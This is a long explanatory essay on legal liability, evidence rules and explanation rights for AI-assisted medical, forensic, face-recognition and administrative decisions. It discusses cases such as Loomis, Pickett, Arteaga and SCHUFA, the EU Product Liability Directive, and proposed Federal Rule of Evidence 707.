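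A doctor who gives the standard dose can point to a guideline, but a radiologist deciding whether a faint spot is a tumour has no such default. An experiment on missed findings is therefore closer to the man's case. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed version, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that half did when an AI had also missed the bleed. The share rose to about 73% when the AI had found it.

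Agreeing with the software therefore gave the radiologist little or no protection, while overruling it when it was right made her position much worse. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits has reason to order another test whenever the software flags something, even if she is confident it is a false alarm.

Learning the AI's error rates did change participants' verdicts. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. The effect was smaller for the missed lung cancer. Bernstein told Brown University that the percentages made jurors "more radiologist friendly".

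That may not always be fair to the patient. The error rate in question, the false omission rate, is the share of the software's "clear" results that are wrong. If one patient in 100 has cancer, a program that called every scan clear would have a false omission rate of only 1% but miss every cancer. A jury that hears only the 1% figure could think the radiologist had excellent reason to trust the software. The patient's lawyer would need to tell them the software's sensitivity too.

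The same researchers then tested whether the order of work matters, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In the case they presented, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient received a drug that made the bleed worse. Of the 142 participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. Of the 140 who read that she had looked at it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. She reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the participants seem to have given her credit for the extra care.

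It is unclear whether reading twice would help the radiologist in the man's case, because nobody has tested its effect when the AI misses the finding too (AJMC, 2026). Participants in these studies also read a short summary on their own, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. None of the experiments tested whether an explanation of the AI's result would change a verdict. The error rate and the order of work did change verdicts, and a hospital can document both without an explanation module.

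### Suing the manufacturer in Europe

A patient in the EU will soon have an easier claim against the manufacturer. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

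One missed tumour doesn't necessarily prove a defect. If the manufacturer said its software finds 95% of tumours, the software will miss five in every 100 even when it works as described. The patient has a better case if the software does much worse than that on tumours like his. He could also cite a provision on products whose very purpose is to prevent damage. It requires courts to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, though they don't have to treat every failure as a defect.

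Black-box software makes a defect hard to prove, and the directive addresses this partly through disclosure. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

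Even with the evidence, the patient may be unable to show what went wrong. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient faces "excessive difficulties" in proving his case, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely. The directive's recitals, which set out its reasoning, give machine learning as an example of complex technology. They also say that a patient doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

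The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but if it can't explain its own model, it may have trouble showing that the model wasn't at fault. Contrary to the usual assumption, the manufacturer therefore needs an explanation more than the patient, who can win without one.

Under the directive, courts must also presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Once Article 13 of the AI Act applies to medical devices, the patient could argue that software breaks such a rule if nobody at the hospital could interpret its output. He would still have to persuade the court that Article 13 is meant to prevent missed cancers.

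A hospital can be a manufacturer too, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that trained its own model to read chest scans might therefore face a claim under the directive as well as a negligence claim.

The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. If the hospital's software was on sale before then, the 1985 directive applies, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether software by itself counts as a product under it.

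### How many countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By early December at least four of the 27 had done so. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve others as having drafts. Germany, one of the twelve, published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Lithuania's parliament had adopted its act in June.

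Many of the remaining countries will miss the deadline. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government still said it would be on time. In a country that is late, a patient generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. He has to use existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

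National laws also differ in ways that matter for AI. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their proposals, so patients there might need to show only difficulties. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this. Germany lets courts order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers and the authorities that monitor products on the market. It has also added a procedure in which an expert reviews the evidence to protect trade secrets. But the court doesn't presume a defect if a third party refuses to disclose something.

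### What an expert witness needs

Some lawyers and computer scientists think courts need technical explanations to decide such cases. Dela Cruz (2022), in *ACM FAccT 2022*, introduces a paper by Henry Fraser, Aaron Snoswell and a colleague that combines court procedure with explanation methods to prevent developers from using their systems' opacity to escape responsibility. An error rate doesn't show why the software missed a particular tumour. If an expert can show that it relied on a label at the edge of the scan, the judge can understand the fault and ask whether the manufacturer should have found it.

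Others think the emphasis on explanation is a mistake. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, analysed 168 legal cases about automated decisions and argues that people can't properly contest a decision without access to the evidence. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 still can't verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, find that even claims with merit often end in settlement or dismissal, because the decisive facts are in models, logs and databases that companies control.

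For the chest scan, an expert would want the original image, the exact software version, its score and alert threshold, the validation data, and a log of what the radiologist saw and when. The expert could then rerun the scan, make the spot slightly larger or brighter, and see when the software detected it. The expert could also run the software on 200 scans with similar small tumours. If the manufacturer had promised that it would find 95% of them and it found only 120 (60%), that would be much better evidence of a defect than a heat map of one scan. This test also wouldn't require the model's weights, which manufacturers are most reluctant to release.

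An expert who has the model and the scan can produce new explanations at any time, using several methods, but nobody can reconstruct a deleted model from an old heat map. The hospital should therefore prioritize preserving the scan and the software version. It should still save whatever explanation the radiologist saw, because that shows what information she had, and because a language model might word its reasons differently the next time.

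The log could affect who pays. If it shows that the radiologist recorded the scan as clear before she saw the software's answer, the manufacturer can argue that its mistake made no difference, because she would have missed the tumour anyway. Reading the scan first may make her look more careful to a jury, but it could also weaken the patient's claim against the manufacturer.

An Australian case shows how access can work. The competition regulator sued the booking site Trivago over how it ranked hotel offers. The judge made each side's experts confer and write a joint report on what they agreed and disagreed about. They agreed that the algorithm gave weight to how much advertisers paid, which contradicted Trivago's claim that it worked in consumers' interest. The judge didn't need an explanation module, because both sides' experts could examine the system.

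An AI's findings and logs can serve as evidence only if someone keeps them. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the findings with the images. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but that may be too short, since the man's cancer took a year to appear. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient can sue up to ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. Matheson advises manufacturers to check that they can still retrieve key safety records.

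### When an explanation shifts the blame

Doctors may come to want explanations for their own protection. Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) expect in *Who moved my scan?* that clinicians who now care more about accuracy than explanations could change their minds as liability rules develop, because an explanation gives them a "defensible record" of their decision.

But the record can just as easily be used against doctors. Suppose the software marks 12 possible spots on every chest scan, with a sentence about each, and a radiologist needs ten seconds to check one. That adds two minutes per scan, or two hours on a day with 60 scans. The hospital hasn't given her the extra time, so she skips most of the marks. When one of them turns out to be cancer, the file shows that the software marked it and she dismissed it. The manufacturer and the hospital look careful, even though the manufacturer chose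 to display 12 marks and the hospital set her workload.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a system she had little control over. As supporters of explanations can point out, a radiologist with no explanation would have signed the report anyway, with even less to check. But a court could still ask whether she had the time and training to use the explanation, and whether it was faithful. In the experiments with doctors, even those with unlimited time followed some wrong advice, so having an explanation is poor evidence that she should have caught the error.

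The directive at least protects the patient from this argument. If a defect in the software and a mistake by the radiologist both caused his injury, the manufacturer can't pay him less because of her mistake. It can't limit its liability to him by contract either. But national law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from her or the hospital.

Radiologists disagree about who should answer for the software. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. When a system works autonomously, there is no radiologist to hold responsible. Raz and colleagues describe ChestLink, which can issue reports by itself in Europe, but only for chest X-rays it finds healthy. If such a system had reported the man's lungs as healthy, he would have had to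 make his claim against its manufacturer or the hospital that chose to use it.

### Informed consent

Before a patient agrees to treatment, the doctor has to tell him about its important risks and the alternatives. This duty doesn't usually cover every tool that helps a doctor read a scan, and few places have a specific rule about AI. Since September 2025, practitioners in Texas who use AI for diagnosis have had to tell their patients, though they don't have to explain how the AI reached its result.

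*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that patients need more than that. It holds that a valid choice must rest on sound medical evidence, and that without explainability nobody can verify that the software interpreted the guidelines and research correctly. Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplained software with the diagnosis of idiopathic disease, which has no known cause. Patients often consent to treatment for such diseases even though their doctors can't tell them why they are ill. By that reasoning, the man needed to know how often the software misses cancer and whether a radiologist would also look at the scan. Raz and colleagues suggest telling patients about the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and perhaps letting them choose, but a hospital with only one system can't offer much choice.

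The man would probably not win his case by arguing that nobody told him about the software. In many legal systems he would have to show that knowing about it would have changed his decision, and that this would have spared him harm. If he had refused the software, the same radiologist would have read the scan without it and might still have missed the spot.

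## What must be shown before a court or the police rely on a machine's finding?

In a malpractice case, the error is often the software's finding itself. In other cases, one side offers a machine's finding as proof, for instance of a broken bone or of who robbed a shop, and the other side must find a way to challenge it. A lawyer can ask a human expert how she reached her conclusion, what else she considered and who is paying her. The lawyer can't question a program this way, and the company that could answer may refuse.

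### Nobody to cross-examine

American courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement from outside the courtroom that a party offers as true, because nobody can question the person who made it. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the US federal evidence rules, points out that the hearsay rule probably doesn't cover AI. The rule's remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process.

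Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that a forensic expert can't get around this right by passing on an absent analyst's testimony as the basis for his own opinion. So a defendant in a drug case can often insist that the analyst who tested the drugs testify. Defendants have no equivalent right when the evidence comes from software, because American courts have generally held that a machine's output isn't a statement by a witness.

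The witness who presents a machine's finding may know very little about how the machine produced it. Furman describes face-recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The manufacturer knows, but may call the design a trade secret. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) reports that many of the best forensic tools are proprietary, and that their makers don't want to expose methods that took years and a lot of money to develop. Their worry about competitors is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a defendant who might go to prison.

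### A secret risk score

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a car used in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret, that rated Loomis at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

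Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the scores because the company kept the weights secret. He also objected that the program described groups of offenders instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the inputs, because the program had used his own answers and his public criminal record. The sentencing judge also had other reasons and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. For future cases, the court ruled that a score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required every report that contains the scores to include a warning to the judge that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's own population, and that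 some studies had raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

Checking the inputs would have revealed a wrong age or another man's conviction, but not that the formula gave age far too much weight. The warnings that a score may be unreliable also don't tell a judge whether to ignore it or trust it a little less. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians trusted the software's uncertain predictions as much as its certain ones.

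### The source code of a DNA program

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court took secrecy more seriously. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police recovered a handgun and a ski mask. The DNA on them came from several people, and the state laboratory's usual methods couldn't resolve the mixture. Prosecutors used Cybergenetics' program TrueAllele, which calculates how much more probable the DNA data would be if a suspect had contributed to the mixture than if a stranger had. The result implicated Corey Pickett.

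Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code. The company offered to let an expert read it under supervision and take notes by hand, but wanted the expert to accept $1 million in liability if any of it leaked. At ten lines an hour, carefully reading the roughly 170,000 lines would take about 17,000 hours, or eight and a half years of full-time work.

Prosecutors argued that validation studies had already shown that the program worked. The court wasn't satisfied, partly because people connected with the company had written many of the studies. It also cited errors that testing had missed in similar software, such as a coding fault in STRmix that affected the figures in 60 cases in Queensland, Australia. The court ruled that a defendant who shows a particular need for the source code of such novel software can get it, along with records of bugs, changes and tests, under an order that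 protects the company's secrets.

Source code lets an expert check whether the program does what its maker claims, which the maker's own validation can't fully establish, but it doesn't explain why the program linked Pickett to the gun. Source code would be less useful for a neural network, because nearly everything a network has learned is in its weights rather than its code. A defence expert would learn more about a network by running it on new cases.

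### The face search in *Arteaga*

In 2019, a man robbed a mobile phone shop in Hudson County, New Jersey. Biometric Update's *Judges decide cops can't use black box biometrics systems in criminal case* reports that a state intelligence centre ran a face search on security camera images and found no match. Detectives then sent the raw footage to the New York police, whose search produced a "possible match", Francisco Arteaga. Two employees picked him out of a digital lineup three weeks after the robbery.

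Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey, and Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that police had little other evidence. The trial judge denied his lawyers' request for information about the search, including the software's error rates, the other candidates, any editing of the picture and the training of the analyst who ran it.

The appeals court reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga* (Mawla, 2023). According to Bloomberg Law's *Suspect Nabbed by Facial Recognition Wins Right to Inspect Tech*, the court held that prosecutors had violated Arteaga's rights by withholding the identity, design, specifications and operation of the technology, because he could have used them to challenge the two eyewitnesses. The police had treated the search as only a lead, but without it, the employees would never have seen his picture.

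Arteaga took a plea deal after nearly four years in jail, so he never got to use the ruling at a trial. A right to information does little to help a defendant who can get out sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting for the information.

A grand jury charged Tybear Miles with murder after another Jersey City shooting, and New Jersey prosecutors used his case to test the limits of the decision. An informant identified a man in security footage by his nickname. According to the *Respondent's Supplemental Brief* for Miles, a face search then gave police a "hit", the informant identified Miles's mugshot, and three other people recognised him in a different video. In its *Appellant's Brief in Support of Motion*, the State of New Jersey argues that the search was irrelevant because the informant would have led officers to those three people anyway.

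The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2025) let the disclosure order stand because the state had used face recognition, so *Arteaga* applied. In June 2026, the state's Supreme Court unanimously decided in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026) how much Miles was entitled to see. Defence lawyers in New Jersey now have to start from that opinion instead of *Arteaga*.

### Ten innocent people

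Suppose police search 10 million licence photos for the face in a blurry video, and the software wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different people. The expected number of false matches is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

The search should therefore return about ten innocent people, whether or not the robber's photo is in the collection. If his photo is there and the software finds it, police have 11 candidates, and one picked at random has a 9% chance of being the robber. If there is only a 50% chance that his photo is there, the chance of picking him falls to about 5%.

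The software also ranks candidates by similarity, and the right person often comes first, so the top candidate is more likely to be the robber than a candidate picked at random. But if the robber isn't in the collection, the top candidate is innocent.

"One in a million" is the chance that one particular innocent person would match. The search covered 10 million innocent people, so about 10 of them would be expected to match. A detective could easily mistake the figure for the chance that the match is wrong. The police could set a stricter threshold, which would return fewer innocent people but miss more real culprits, especially in dark or blurry pictures.

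A lineup is a poor way to check a match from a face search. The software has picked the few people out of 10 million who look most like the robber, so a witness may well choose one of them in good faith. If police suspect a man because of his phone records, a witness who recognises his face adds new evidence. But after a face search, police already suspect him because he looks like the robber, and the witness mostly confirms the resemblance.

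### Arrests of the wrong person

This has happened repeatedly. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop. A face search had ranked his old licence photo ninth among 243 candidates. A security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, then picked him from a photo lineup. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face search alone, or on a lineup that followed directly from one.

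Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 over a theft at a hotel about 30 miles from where he was at the time. The *Washington Post* had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025.

That April, New York police also wrongly arrested Trevis Williams on an accusation that he had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan, the *New York Times* reported. The search had returned six candidates, and the woman picked him. But she had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter, and Williams's phone location data put him about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

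Nobody knows how many people have been wrongly arrested after a face search. Police don't always tell a defendant that they used one, and innocent people who plead guilty may never find out. Supporters can fairly reply that face searches also solve crimes, and that officers in the known cases ignored evidence they could have checked in an afternoon. Because officers can neglect such evidence, what they know about the search matters even more.

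### Before an arrest or a public appeal

Rules of evidence govern trials, so they don't prevent a bad arrest. American police need probable cause, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed the crime. Maryland passed a law in 2024 under which a face search can't be the only basis for probable cause, but many states have no such law. An investigator who receives a candidate's name should at least learn:

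- how many photos the software searched, and how many candidates it returned
- where this candidate ranked, and how close the others' scores were
- how often the software makes false matches with pictures of this quality, and with people of the candidate's sex, age and ethnicity
- whether anyone edited the picture first
- whether another search of the same person's face found nothing.

Ethnicity is on the list because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that many programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though the best programs did much better. The failed search in New Jersey shows why the last item matters. A detective who knew only about the New York result would have had too much confidence in it, although the New Jersey search didn't clear Arteaga, since the state may not have had his photo.

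None of these items explains why the software matched the two faces. Even if an explanation module correctly showed that the match depended on the eyes and jaw, the detective would still not know how many other people have similar ones. For a face search, error rates and the size of the collection are more useful than reasons. The detective then needs evidence unrelated to the face, such as a phone's location, a fingerprint or a receipt.

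A public appeal needs even more care, because police can't withdraw a photo from the internet the way they can release a suspect. In April 2019, Sri Lankan police published a picture of Amara Majeed, a student at Brown University in the United States, as a suspect in the Easter bombings. A face-recognition error reportedly caused the mistake. Police corrected it the same day, but she had already received death threats. To ask for the public's help, police can publish the original footage instead of a candidate's photo. If they publish the photo, callers who recognise the candidate confirm only the person's name, and later witnesses may remember the face from the news instead of from the crime.

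### The test for experts

If an expert presents a machine's finding at a federal trial, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. The side that calls the expert must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not that

- her knowledge will help the jury
- she has based her opinion on enough facts or data
- her principles and methods are reliable
- she has applied them reliably to this case.

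Under the Daubert standard, which comes from a 1993 US Supreme Court decision, a judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence can ask whether anyone has tested the method behind it, how often the method goes wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether standards control its use and whether the field accepts it.

The rule covers a witness who testifies as an expert, but it does not clearly cover a printout offered on its own or by someone who only ran the program. According to the National Law Review, a party who offers AI output this way usually only has to show that it is relevant and authentic, meaning that it is what the party says it is. A printout can be authentic even if the program that produced it is faulty.

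Furman's committee proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice opposed, and comments opened in August. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it would have to pass the same four-part test, even if no expert testified. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

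### Objections from both sides of the bar

The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it was, 27 wanted changes, and 27 opposed it.

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers for injured people, objected that the rule was too broad and could subject ordinary evidence such as location data and security footage to the expert test, National Law Review reports. Other critics worried that the cost of hiring experts would favour the side with more money.

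*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that promotes free enterprise, argues that the proposed rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Several commenters similarly said that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would look like permission not to call one. The law professor Andrea Roth replied, "The status quo already allows this," in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems right about the law, though a rule could still make the practice more common.

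The American Bar Association called the proposal redundant because the existing expert rules can handle computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Others accepted the proposal's aim but objected to its method. One submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *January 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) objects that judges would have to adapt language about human experts to models and algorithms. But if machines had separate standards, an expert who relied on software would have to satisfy both sets.

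The rule also had supporters. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses it on the ground that AI output often functions as expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI findings without experts, especially in criminal cases.

### The redraft, and what came of it

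On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It preferred a new version that covered only artificial intelligence, dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required a party to give notice before using such evidence. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

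The committee that supervises Furman's committee took no action on the rule in June, and the redraft went to a meeting with outside specialists in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and that the committee appeared split. The same meeting considered a separate rule on deepfakes, which got most of the news coverage. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* quotes an OpenAI adviser who doubted there would ever be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images.

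In early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the Rule 707 project. The committee has agreed that, even if the project is revived, the revised rule will need a new round of public comment. A rule published in the summer of 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028, so December 2029 now looks like the earliest date for Rule 707.

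The delay has a limited effect on defendants like Loomis, Pickett and Arteaga. The rule would bind only federal courts, though many states copy federal evidence rules. Even in a state that copied it, the rule wouldn't have covered Loomis's score, because such rules generally don't apply at sentencing. Prosecutors in *Pickett* had an expert, so the ordinary expert test applied. In *Arteaga*, prosecutors could have relied on the two employees at trial without mentioning the search. All three defendants needed disclosure of how the software worked, which an admissibility rule provides only indirectly.

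### Reliable or explained

Rule 702 requires reliability, which is different from explainability. An astrologer can explain exactly how she reached a forecast, but a judge should still exclude it. A blood test can be reliable even if nobody in the courtroom understands its chemistry.

The committee's draft note on Rule 707 falls between requiring an explanation and accepting testing alone. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability hasn't been proved. But the party offering the result can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and show, for instance through validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes.

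The note also says that judges reviewing the testing should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. They should ask whether someone can reproduce the result, and whether the other side has learned enough about how and why the process works. Judges could already ask most of these questions under Rule 702.

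Validation across many cases doesn't establish that a method worked in the case on trial. The fourth part of Rule 702 partly addresses this by requiring the expert to show that the method worked reliably on the facts of that case. Excellent results on passport photos don't show that a face recognition program can reliably identify a man in a hood under a street light.

### A scan in the courtroom

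The same questions arise when the finding is medical. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* describes the committee's example, a malpractice suit in which a party offers an AI system's report that the doctor missed a diagnosis. These questions probably arise more often in injury claims.

Suppose a woman sues a driver who hit her car. A hospital's software has marked a small fracture on a CT scan of her neck and labeled it "fracture, 91%". The driver's insurer says there is no fracture, or that it is old. Her lawyer could try to offer the printout by itself, but a jury might give the 91% far too much weight, so the judge should want an expert.

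The expert first has to explain what task the software performs. Hospitals often use such programs to move urgent scans to the front of the queue. A program validated for that task may not have been tested as proof of an injury, and it may provide no information about when or how the bone broke, which is what the insurer disputes. The committee's note calls this shift in use "function creep".

The expert also has to explain how strong the finding is. Suppose that in tests the software flagged 90% of fractured necks and 5% of unbroken ones. Its mark then multiplies the odds of a fracture by 0.90/0.05, or 18. If the other evidence put the chance of a fracture at one in ten, the mark raises it to two in three; if the chance was even, the mark raises it to about 95%. The expert can give the figure of 18 and say which patients and scanners it came from. But the starting odds depend on the crash,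 the pain and the examination, so no single number on the screen can be the probability that this woman broke her neck.

Most importantly, she should say whether she can see the fracture herself. If she can, the software only helped her look in the right place. She can point to the fracture, and the insurer's lawyer can ask why it isn't a blood vessel or a normal groove in the bone. If she can't see it, she is asking the jury to believe the software, and she has to know its training, testing and error rates well enough to defend it. A heat map over the bone doesn't remove that need. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the maps for false alarms were often centred on the chest just as well as those for correct findings.

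In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ruled in May 2026 that the prompts an expert gives a chatbot are part of her methodology, so the other side can demand them. Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) calls it the first federal decision on the point. The district court suspended the order 16 days later, and it was still on hold in early December, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026).

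The same article uses a Texas case about a fatal explosion to illustrate why prompts can matter so much. An engineer testifying for the manufacturer 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, although the court had not ordered him to. The history included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M and returned a verdict of $61.5 million. Nobody can say how much the chat history contributed to the verdict, but it let the other side's lawyer show the jury this request, which no explanation in the finished report would have revealed.

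A medical expert's prompts could be just as revealing. Linzmayer and Elhadad's tests showed that a language model can adopt an answer stated in the question without mentioning that it was there. If the woman's expert told a chatbot that the neck was broken and then asked it to describe the scan, the insurer needs to see that prompt.

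## What can a person demand to be told about an automated decision?

A judge can order an expert to hand over prompts, but most people affected by an automated decision never get as far as a judge. They get a letter. In an invented case, a woman who has needed help at home since a stroke receives this one from her city council:

> We have reassessed your care. From 1 March you will receive 25 hours a week instead of 40.

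An assessor visited her flat and filled in a form. The council's software, which a company trained on thousands of earlier care plans, then used the form to set her care at 25 hours. The letter mentions neither step. She can object that 25 hours is too few, but she can't tell whether the assessor wrote down something wrong, the software made a mistake or the council changed its policy.

### What the GDPR promises

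Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Losing 15 hours of care a week would almost certainly qualify. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, she can demand that a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data.

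Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation to tell people about automated decision-making when it collects data from them (Article 13), when it gets their data from someone else (Article 14), and whenever they ask (Article 15). Each time, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and isn't binding by itself. Article 22 repeats the recital's other safeguards but omits the explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that people had only a right to general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information isn't meaningful unless it helps a person use her other rights,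 and that she can hardly contest a decision without knowing what it was based on.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a credit model in which income has half the weight overall, but one applicant was refused because of their credit history. If the lender discloses only the overall weights, the applicant will try to fix the wrong thing. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court thought overall weights were enough, while an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) wanted the reasons for the individual result as well. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still treats it as contested whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation.

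### When a score is already a decision

The CJEU first had to settle who makes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

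The German court that heard her case noticed that if the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe her any information about the logic of the score. The lender couldn't supply it because it didn't have it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. National Law Review notes that the ruling rejected SCHUFA's argument that any harm came from its customers' independent decisions.

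The ruling could help the woman with the care letter if the council replies that a care manager signed off the 25 hours. If managers change the software's figure in only two cases out of 100, the decision is automated in practice, despite the signature. If they change it in 40, the council has a much better argument that a person decided. The CJEU didn't set a threshold. It was also ruling on contracts, so applying the case to public benefits or a diagnosis would extend it. That seems reasonable, because a care manager or doctor may know as little about where a score came from as the lender did.

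### What counts as meaningful information

The *SCHUFA* judgment did not settle how much a person must be told, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she couldn't afford it. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet had told her little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also disclosed a score that made her look very creditworthy. That score is hard to reconcile with the refusal of a €10 contract, so the explanation she received apparently didn't cover the assessment that led to it.

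A second Austrian court asked an expert what the company should disclose. His list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted the company to list the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify all this.

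The CJEU instead held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company could give her a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

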